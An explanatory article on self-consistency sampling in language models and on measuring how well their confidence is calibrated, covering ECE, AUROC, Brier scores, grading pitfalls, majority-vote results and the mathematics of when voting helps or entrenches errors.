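# Self-consistency sampling and calibrated self-knowledge in language models

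## Sampling, confidence and how calibration is measured

Large language models write text one piece at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. In self-consistency sampling, a user asks one model the same question many times and keeps the most common answer. Calibration research examines whether the confidence attached to a model's answers matches how often those answers are right. The two are related because the spread of repeated answers is a sign of confidence, and because both help people judge how far to rely on an answer that nobody has checked.

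*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) includes a prompt that lists five attempts at 33 + 4: 37, 37, 40, 36 and 37. The obvious answer to return is 37, which has three of the five votes, but it is harder to decide how confident to be in it. The vote share might suggest 60%. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time would give five matching wrong answers, and its vote share would suggest 100%. Checking whether 60% is the right figure requires measuring, over many questions, how often answers with that much agreement are correct.

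### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it gives one fixed output for a given question. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these values stay the same at temperature 1 and become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature nears zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

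Language models usually do better on problems with several steps if they write a reasoning chain, the intermediate text that leads to the final answer. Sampling then varies the chain as well as the answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from PaLM-540B, a Google model. A cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, produced a chain that subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely final answer because many chains, each improbable on its own, can lead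 to the same answer.

### Four sources of confidence

Agreement among samples is the share that give the most common answer, which is 60% for 33 + 4. Measuring it requires no access to the model's workings, but each extra run costs money.

Token probabilities require only a single run, provided that the company behind the model discloses them. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. Every factor is below 1, so a long answer tends to score lower than a short one regardless of quality, and researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean instead. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, planned to test token probabilities against outcomes but found that reasoning chains interfered. Once a chain has concluded that the answer should be C,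 that earlier text skews the probability of C as the final token. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true", which they call P(True), rather than the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

A user can also ask the model how confident it is. Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model writes about its own answer, such as "80% sure". It is available for any model through any interface, and it is the only one of these signals that most users see.

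Researchers with access to a model's internals can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to the next token) to predict whether the answer is right. Training it requires questions with answers already marked right or wrong, and a probe that works on one kind of question may not work on another.

These signals can disagree about the same answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Calling a model "calibrated" therefore means little without naming the signal.

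### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy at every level, so that, for example, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

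$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win:

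$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

where p⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and p⁻ that of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving every one of them would leave AUROC as it was.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

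$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

An invented example shows how the three measures differ. Model A answers 200 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 100 of its answers, of which 70 are right, and 60% to the other 100, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second, so ECE is 0.10. The squared error in the 90% group is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one; in the 60% group it is 0.16 and 0.36. These errors add up to 49, and dividing by 200 gives a Brier score of 0.245. AUROC compares each of the 130 right answers with each of the 70 wrong ones, which makes 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,800 pairs and the two tie in 4,500. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100, or about 0.555.

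Model B gets the same 130 questions right but reports 65% confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (90% and 60%) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| Model B (always 65%) | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| Model A after correction (70% and 60%) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this degenerate case as a reason to report ECE and AUROC together. Weather forecasters have long known about the same problem. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) remark in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a forecast that only repeats the historical average for the date is calibrated by construction. Such a forecast often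 lacks sharpness, however, meaning that its probabilities stay bunched in the middle.

Model A's fault is easier to fix. Anyone with a record of its past answers could read its 90% as 70%, and the table's last row shows the result. Relabelling wouldn't help Model B, because it gives every answer the same confidence, which provides no information about which answers to check.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which ECE is not. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they really hold, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score the proof is short. If the true chance of being right is q and the report is p, the expected score is

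$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and this is lowest when p equals q. With the plain distance between p and y in place of its square, the property disappears: at a true chance of 70%, the report with the lowest expected penalty would be 100%. ECE fails in another way, since Model B's habit of repeating its average accuracy is enough to bring it to zero. Strict propriety is what makes the Brier score a candidate for a reward in training.

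The second term, q(1−q), depends on how predictable the model's success is, not on the report. Brier scores are therefore comparable only on the same questions, and they do not measure calibration alone, although researchers sometimes read them that way. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and ranked them by the Brier score of their stated confidence. Someone who guessed at random and always reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875 despite perfect calibration, and five of the 15 models did worse. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and scored 0.103. Claude Opus 4.6 was less accurate but had the same score to three decimals. The scores alone do not show whether it made up the difference through better calibration or better discrimination.

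Neither ECE nor the Brier score shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. To show this, ffrench-Constant and colleagues and Michael and colleagues both report average confidence minus accuracy. Model A's difference is +0.10, so it is overconfident.

### Why ECE depends on the bins

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 100 answers and gets 80 right, then gives 60% confidence to another 100 and gets 70 right. With ten equal-width bins, the groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.10. With two bins, both groups fall into the upper one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 75%. ECE is then zero because the first group's overconfidence cancels the second group's underconfidence.

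Adding more bins does not fully solve this, because bins with few answers give noisy estimates. A bin that holds a single answer at 70% confidence will show a gap of 0.3 if the answer is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, even if 70% was the correct probability. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes the choice of bin count as a trade-off, since fewer bins increase bias and more bins increase variance.

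Language models make the problem worse by repeating the same few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's replies. Most bins are then nearly empty, and a small shift in a boundary can move a large block of answers into a different bin. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. With ten bins that each held the same number of answers, it fell to 0.051. The answers and confidences were identical throughout, so the choice of bins alone can change the measured error by a factor of two.

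Comparisons depend less on the choice of bins than absolute figures do. Dai and Wang's ranking of confidence scales stayed the same with 10, 15 and 20 bins. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports values from 0.133 to 0.156 for one set of confidences under five binning rules, but the original confidences scored worse than two corrected versions under every rule.

Conventions also differ in other ways. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins of equal size. On multiple-choice questions, they count only the option to which the model gives the highest probability, which they say produces a larger ECE than counting every option. Michael and colleagues add an eleventh bin for confidence of exactly 100%. A difference in ECE between two papers may therefore reflect their methods more than their models.

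### What counts as correct

All of these measures require a confidence and a mark of right or wrong for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that most benchmarks already supply what is needed, yet they found no calibration figures in the public reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the evidence on calibration comes from outside researchers, and much of it depends on how they chose to mark answers.

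Marking an answer or counting votes for it requires a rule for when two answers are the same. In another sum in the prompt by Kadavath and colleagues, 28,347 appears among the attempts and the proposed answer is 28347, which a program that compares characters would treat as a different answer. "Washington" and "George Washington" present the same problem. Unless such variants are merged, votes for the same answer are split, and the token probability of a single idea is spread over its wordings. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by extracting the first number after the phrase "The answer is", and they restrict their method to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set.

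Researchers can check answers in mathematics and code fairly exactly, by comparing final values or running tests. Even these checks can involve some judgement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that many evaluations use a language model to decide whether answers such as 1.5 and 3/2 are equivalent. For free text, researchers either score how closely the wording matches a reference answer or use another language model to judge the response.

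In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight confidence methods on four models and four datasets, and found that changing only the grader changed how the methods ranked. They trace part of this to length. Some overlap scores favour short answers, and so do raw sequence probabilities, so the two can appear to agree about quality because both reward brevity. Answer length alone did well as a confidence measure under those graders but ranked last under language-model judges.

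Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show how much a researcher could inflate a method's ranking by choosing the grader. One simple method, which uses only the least probable token in an answer, ranked in the top three on 12.5% of their datasets when they averaged over several graders, and on 50% when they picked the most favourable one.

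Random marking errors do less harm than errors that correlate with the confidence signal. By a formula from Ielanskyi and colleagues, a grader that flips 10% of its marks at random would lower a true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74 in a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Such random errors pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. Correlated errors favour some methods, and more data will not average them out. Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges, which agreed best with human annotators on 450 samples, but they advise checking each judge against people before using it on a new task. They also warn against using one model to both supply the confidence and mark the answers, since the same error could then raise the confidence and cause a wrong answer to be marked right.

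## Majority voting over sampled reasoning chains

Once a program can tell when two answers are the same, it can count them, and self-consistency requires little more than that. Wang and colleagues start with a prompt that contains a few hand-written examples with the reasoning spelled out, which leads the model to write reasoning of its own before it answers. They sample m chains independently, extract the final answer from each, discard the reasoning and return the answer that occurs most often. This takes no extra training, no labelled data and no second model. If chain i ends in the answer aᵢ, the method returns

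$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term inside the sum is 1 if chain i ends in a and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for a. In the cyclist problem, both sampled chains end in 25, so 25 gets two votes and would still win if the greedy answer of 40 were counted as a third.

Wang and colleagues call this marginalising over the reasoning. In probability theory, to marginalise over a variable is to add up the probabilities of all its values, so that it drops out. Here the variable is the reasoning chain r, and what remains is the total probability that the model ends at answer a when it gets question q:

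$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid q)$$

There are far too many possible chains to compute this sum directly, so self-consistency estimates it by sampling. Chains are sampled in proportion to their probability, so the share of samples that end in a approximates P(a | q). Suppose the most probable chain has a probability of 10% and ends in the answer 40, while twelve others have 5% each and end in the answer 25. A search for the most probable chain would return 40, but a majority vote over 40 samples would almost always return 25, which has a total probability of 60%.

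In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this account by comparing small votes with very large ones. As the number of samples grew, the vote settled on the model's most probable answer, which is not always correct, and accuracy levelled off.

The vote also does not check the reasoning that it discards. In another of the 2022 examples, the question is whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. Greedy decoding produced the answer yes. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, no, but one of them relied on population figures that Wang and colleagues describe as not exactly right.

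### The results of 2022

Wang and colleagues tested four language models, all since superseded: Google's UL2-20B, LaMDA-137B and PaLM-540B, whose names include their size in billions of parameters, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They sampled 40 chains per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 and averaged the results over 10 runs. The baseline was greedy decoding with the same prompt. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions requiring some general knowledge.

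| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 | 7.3 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 | 27.7 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

Majority voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 points without changing the model, but raised UL2-20B's by only 3.2. On a task that asks for the last letters of four words, UL2-20B scored zero with and without voting, because voting cannot select an answer that no chain reaches. Commonsense questions also benefited less than arithmetic. PaLM-540B gained 6.3 points on StrategyQA and 1.7 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. This may be partly because these questions have few possible answers, and when the only options are yes and no, all the wrong chains give the same answer.

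Voting also improved accuracy on a task where reasoning had lowered it. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM-540B scored 85.8% when it answered directly and 81.0% when it reasoned first. A majority vote over reasoned answers raised the score to 88.4%.

Wang and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 chains. Accuracy kept rising with more chains, but they suggest starting with 5 or 10, which gives most of the gain for a fraction of the computation.

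### What produces the gain

To test whether sampling forty chains beats sampling one only because one of the forty is very good, Wang and colleagues used sample-and-rank, which draws the same number of chains as voting but keeps the one to which the model gives the highest probability. On the older GPT-3 version, sample-and-rank improved accuracy, but by much less than voting did.

Weighting each chain's vote by its probability did not improve PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K. A plain count scored 74.4%, while weighting by length-corrected probability scored 74.1%. The corrected probabilities were nearly equal across chains, so the weights hardly changed the totals. Weighting by raw probability scored only 59.9%. Raw probabilities tend to be higher for short chains, so a few of these can outweigh the rest. A probable chain also already comes up more often in the sample, so the weight counts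 its probability twice.

One more variant shows how much depends on the count. It divides each answer's total weight by its number of votes, so an answer with one vote can beat an answer with thirty. With length-corrected probabilities, accuracy fell to 22.1%, far below the 56.5% of greedy decoding. The model's probabilities alone were a poor guide to which chain was right, while the number of chains that agreed was a good one. (Later methods that use other confidence signals as weights have had more varied results.)

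The remaining comparisons vary how the model generates different answers. Beam search builds several high-probability chains in parallel and drops the less probable ones. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, UL2-20B scored 16.1% with the most probable of ten beams. A vote over the ten beams scored 21.2%, and a vote over ten random samples scored 25.3%. Beams tend to be near copies of one another, so ten of them provide less independent evidence than ten samples do.

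Changing the prompt is another way to get different answers. On LaMDA-137B, greedy decoding with the example problems in 40 different orders, followed by a vote over the 40 answers, scored 19.2% on GSM8K. A single greedy answer scored 17.1%, and a vote over 40 sampled chains scored 27.7%. Both votes used 40 answers, so the difference between them must come from how the answers were produced. Three separately written prompts did no better, at 18.6%.

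Wang and colleagues hypothesize that voting helps because correct chains tend to agree on the final answer even when their steps differ, whereas wrong chains make different errors and so reach different answers. Diversity would then be useful because it makes wrong chains less likely to agree. A test with very short chains is consistent with this explanation. When LaMDA-137B wrote only equations instead of sentences, voting raised its accuracy from 5.0% to just 6.5%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the equations leaving little room for variation.

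Random sampling makes reasoning chains more diverse, but it also causes mistakes. Li and colleagues measured both effects on mathematics problems by changing the temperature in steps of 0.1. As the temperature rose, single samples became less accurate, while majority votes over very many samples became more accurate, with accuracy often peaking near a temperature of 1. The best temperature was lower with fewer samples. At a high temperature the votes spread over many answers, so a handful of samples may not be enough to show which answer leads.

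### Answers that a program cannot count

Counting identical answers works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two summaries of the same report will rarely match word for word. Programmers had partly solved this problem for code by running the candidate programs on the same inputs and grouping those that gave the same outputs. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) proposed a more general method, which puts all the sampled responses into a single prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent one. This removes the need for a program to extract an answer from each response.

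One of their examples is a question whose answer is a list of names. No two of the sampled lists were identical, so counting exact matches would not have produced a winner. The model picked the list whose individual names appeared most often in the other lists.

They tested the method with eight samples per question on two models, Google's PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The benchmarks included MATH, which consists of competition math problems, BIRD-SQL, which asks for database queries, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 judged whether the TruthfulQA answers were true.

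| Accuracy (%) | Greedy | Counted vote | Model's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PaLM 2-L | 85.7 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| MATH, PaLM 2-L | 30.8 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| GSM8K, gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.4 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| BIRD-SQL, gpt-3.5-turbo | 42.4 | 45.6 (by running the code) | 45.5 |
| TruthfulQA, PaLM 2-L | 62.1 | not possible | 67.7 |

On tasks where answers can be counted, the model's selections were within a point of majority voting in accuracy. Accuracy on GSM8K varied by only about 0.3 points across five random orderings of the responses. More responses did not always help, as going from 8 samples to 16 lowered accuracy on GSM8K and made the selections match the majority vote less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting caused this.

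The evidence on summaries is harder to interpret. For government reports, selecting the most consistent of the sampled summaries raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human summary, from 38.8 to 40.2. Selecting the most detailed one instead raised it to 42.4. The human summaries were about 500 words long, so a fuller summary may score better partly because it contains more of the same words.

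Researchers also use majority voting where answers can't be counted by exact match. *PoTRE* (2026), a study of reasoning methods, counts exact matches when answers have a fixed form, but for open-ended finance questions it asks a model to read up to 16 answers and identify the most common one. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) generates one answer from several parallel reasoning chains rather than selecting among finished answers. It averages the chains' predictions for each token of the answer, then adds the chosen token to every chain before moving on to the next. This method matched or slightly exceeded majority voting on mathematics and science questions, and it also improved open-ended answers.

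Small models are much worse at selecting from their own responses. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, tested three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. On their main model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-selection gave no measurable improvement in mathematics with any number of samples, and with 16 it scored 12 points below a single answer on a set of 50 problems. They compared it with a method in which a separate program, not the model, selects the response. The program turns each response into a vector representing its meaning, groups nearby vectors, and returns the most central response of the largest group. For mathematics it groups the extracted answers instead, so it is almost the same as an ordinary vote. With 32 samples, this method raised accuracy on 200 competition problems from 59% to 67.5%.

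Neither method improved responses to open-ended questions much. The largest average gain from grouping by meaning was 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, which Ahmed and Elafifi attribute to a lack of variety. All 64 responses to "Should I buy a horse?" opened the same way and differed only in the factors they listed. Across 120 open-ended prompts, the largest group typically held 97% of the responses, compared with 38% for the base model, which had no instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is a likely cause, but the two models also differ in competence, and the measure can treat responses with the same format and different content as equivalent. Raising the temperature to 1.5 restored some variety but lowered quality by 0.81 points, more than the vote could recover.

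### Voting with reasoning models

Reasoning models such as GPT-5 Thinking write one long chain, often thousands of tokens, in which they try out approaches, check intermediate results and correct mistakes before they answer. Majority voting over such chains still improves accuracy substantially on hard mathematics.

Recent tests mostly compare the vote with the average accuracy of a single random sample, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than a comparison with greedy decoding would. In tests by Chen and colleagues, for example, PaLM 2-L scored 82.9% on GSM8K with a random sample and 85.7% with greedy decoding.

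Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, measured the accuracy of majority votes over 512 chains on open-weight reasoning models, averaging the results over 64 repetitions. Voting raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 91.8% to 97.0% on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, and from 78.9% to 92.9% on 30 problems from HMMT, a harder tournament. It raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B from 68.9% to 72.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, going from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 took 511 extra chains per question and 100 million extra tokens in all.

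Results with fewer samples are less uniform. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HeavySkill*, included several leading models from 2025. With 16 samples per question, they report these changes from the average single answer to the vote:

| Accuracy (%), single → vote | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 91.9 → 96.7 | 89.8 → 86.7 | 85.6 → 86.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 83.1 → 90.0 | 69.4 → 80.0 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
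| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95.2 → 96.7 | 88.5 → 93.3 | 85.3 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 87.3 → 90.0 | 78.5 → 83.3 | 80.2 → 81.3 |

The voting figures appear to come from one vote per question, and a single question on either mathematics test is worth 3.3 points. GPT-5's loss on HMMT is therefore about one question, and with eight samples voting scored higher, at 93.3% against 90.4%. The losses on GPQA Diamond are harder to attribute to chance. Kimi K2's loss is about ten questions, and voting over eight samples also lowered both its score and Claude's. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting also lowered two small models' chance of a correct answer on most GPQA Diamond questions.

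Reasoning models usually differ from older ones in size and training too, which confounds comparisons. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this by testing two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, and added four other models for breadth. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a majority vote over eight samples added an average of 1.1 points with reasoning and 3.5 without. The reasoning models had less to gain because they were already right about 96% of the time, and in both groups the gain was a quarter of the remaining errors. On harder tests, voting helped the reasoning models more, adding 9.2 points against 4.7 on AIME problems and 5.3 against 3.5 on GPQA Diamond.

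In the same data, a single long chain was more accurate than a vote over several short ones and used fewer tokens. With reasoning on, one answer from Qwen3-8B was right 94.8% of the time on MATH-500 and took about 5,250 tokens. A vote of eight with reasoning off was right 89.4% of the time and took about 9,600 tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result on tasks that require many steps in sequence. A vote over short answers from Google's Gemma 3 used as many tokens as written-out reasoning but improved accuracy only slightly, while the reasoning improved it a great deal.

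Not every way of using tokens in sequence beats voting. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared repeated sampling with two methods that prompt a model to criticise and revise its own answer. On models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, repeated sampling did better when given the same number of tokens.

On tests that a model has nearly mastered, voting can add little accuracy yet remove most of the remaining errors. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 at about 15 times the cost, and calls this wasteful. But the gain of 1.6 points removes four out of five errors, which could justify the cost where errors are serious. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points with 20 samples on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. Loo used 250 questions for that model, so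 the gain amounts to one question. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 dipped slightly beyond 15 samples, which Loo attributes to noise from the extra chains. But a second model picked the most consistent answer in these tests, so the dip may reflect the difficulty of comparing many responses in one prompt, which universal self-consistency also faces, rather than a flaw in counting votes.

High accuracy does not fully explain small gains from voting, either. In *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025) tested older models on mathematics problems with images. Voting added between 8.5 and 10.4 points for three open models. It lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by half a point, even though that model had plenty of room to improve on its single-chain accuracy of 84.8%.

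Some developers now have a model read its own samples and write a new answer. Unlike in universal self-consistency, the model need not side with the majority. Wang, Guo and colleagues instruct it to examine each attempt critically and to solve the problem afresh if all of them look wrong. On GPQA Diamond with 16 samples, Kimi K2 scored 87.5% this way, compared with 80.3% by majority vote. They also tried the method with a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions. Where fewer than half the samples were right, the model solved more than 500 questions and left about 1,400 unsolved. Where more than half were right, it got about 30 wrong.

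Replacing the majority answer can raise overall accuracy while still turning many correct answers into wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore tests ways of replacing it on three open reasoning models and counts corrected errors and spoiled answers separately. Some methods with similar accuracy gains spoiled different numbers of correct answers. Letting a stronger model overrule a weaker model's vote could help the weaker model, but the tests did not show that this was better than using the stronger model alone.

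## When more votes help and when they entrench an error

More votes make the majority more likely to match the model's most probable answer, which helps when that answer is right and entrenches the error when it is wrong.

### Two possible answers

Suppose a question has only two possible answers and each sample is right with probability q, independently of the others. A vote over five samples is right if at least three of them are:

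$$P_5(q) = 10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5$$

Five votes turn 60% accuracy into about 68%, and 40% into about 32%. With 101 votes, these rise to about 98% and fall to about 2%. Voting leaves 50% accuracy unchanged.

Two extra votes can change the result only if the count is as close as it can be. If the correct answer is one vote behind, two more correct votes put it ahead. If it is one vote ahead, two more wrong votes put it behind. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, subtracts the second probability from the first to get the exact effect of going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3:

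$$P_{2n+3}(q) - P_{2n+1}(q) = \binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,[q(1-q)]^{\,n+1}\,(2q-1)$$

The last factor is positive when q is above 50% and negative when it is below, so adding votes steadily raises accuracy on a question in the first case and steadily lowers it in the second. Each additional pair of votes changes accuracy by less than the pair before. When q is 60%, the first two extra votes add 4.8 points and the next two add 3.5. Adding one vote to an odd number doesn't change accuracy if ties are broken by a coin flip, so four votes are exactly as accurate as three.

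### Several possible answers and the vote margin

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a single sample from a model is correct 35% of the time on each of two questions. On the first, the errors are spread over 13 wrong answers with 5% each, so the correct answer wins once there are enough samples. On the second, one wrong answer gets 45% of the samples and the other errors are scattered, so the correct answer loses once there are enough samples.

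Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, express this difference as the vote margin, which is the probability of the correct answer y minus that of the most likely wrong one:

$$\Delta = p(y) - \max_{a \neq y} p(a)$$

The margin is +30 points on the first question and −10 on the second.

To see how quickly a vote settles, compare the model's most likely answer, with probability u, against one rival, with probability v. Each sample adds one to the leader's lead with probability u, subtracts one with probability v, and otherwise leaves it alone. The rival can win only if the lead is zero or negative after b samples. For any positive number λ, the chance of that is at most the average value of e raised to the power −λ times the lead. Because the samples are independent, this average is a product of b identical factors:

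$$\left(1 - u - v + u e^{-\lambda} + v e^{\lambda}\right)^b$$

The factor is smallest when e^λ equals √(u/v), which gives

$$P(\text{rival ties or overtakes}) \le \left[1 - (\sqrt{u} - \sqrt{v})^2\right]^b$$

The right-hand side shrinks exponentially as b grows. Adding up the bounds for all the rivals gives an upper limit on the chance that the vote misses the model's most likely answer. The derivation doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct, which is why Li and Long call voting a "mode amplifier" (the mode is the most common value).

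On the first question, a vote over 40 samples misses the correct answer at most 3.9% of the time. On the second, the correct answer wins about 24% of the time with 40 samples, but at most 4.3% of the time with 500.

*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed to resolve a margin grows roughly as one over the square of the margin, so half the margin takes about four times the samples. The bound above also implies that a lead of 45% to 35% takes about four times as many samples to establish as a lead of 15% to 5%, even though the margin is the same.

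Li and Long also estimated how often the margin is negative, using nine samples for each MATH-500 problem. A wrong answer beat the correct one on 28.4% of problems for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On most of these the correct answer never appeared, but for each model it appeared at least once and lost on 6.6% of all problems. They cut every solution off at 1,024 tokens, so the models may have failed some problems they could have solved with a higher limit.

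### What "independent" means

Once the model, prompt and question are fixed, two samples are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the other. But both come from the same model, so if the model has learned something false, each sample is likely to repeat it.

When questions vary in difficulty, more votes can help on some and entrench errors on others. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy on half of its two-option questions and 30% on the other half, for an average of 60%. If it answers a randomly chosen question correctly, the chance that a second sample is also right is 75%, because the question is probably one of the easy ones. Taking the majority of five votes lowers average accuracy to about 58%, whereas it would raise it to 68% if accuracy were 60% on every question. Classical jury theorems, under which a large enough group of better-than-chance voters is almost certain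 to be right, apply to the easy questions but not to the average.

Althoubi measured the chance that two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same problem are identical, using Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. This chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 38% to 51% on MATH-500 and from 65% to 77% on GPQA Diamond. The reasoning models made fewer errors, so part of the increase could have come from comparing different problems. But when only problems on which both versions erred were counted, the increase remained in all nine comparisons that had enough of them.

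Reasoning therefore makes the remaining errors harder to outvote, but it leaves fewer of them. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Both effects help explain why Althoubi found that voting removed about the same fraction of errors on MATH-500 in both groups.

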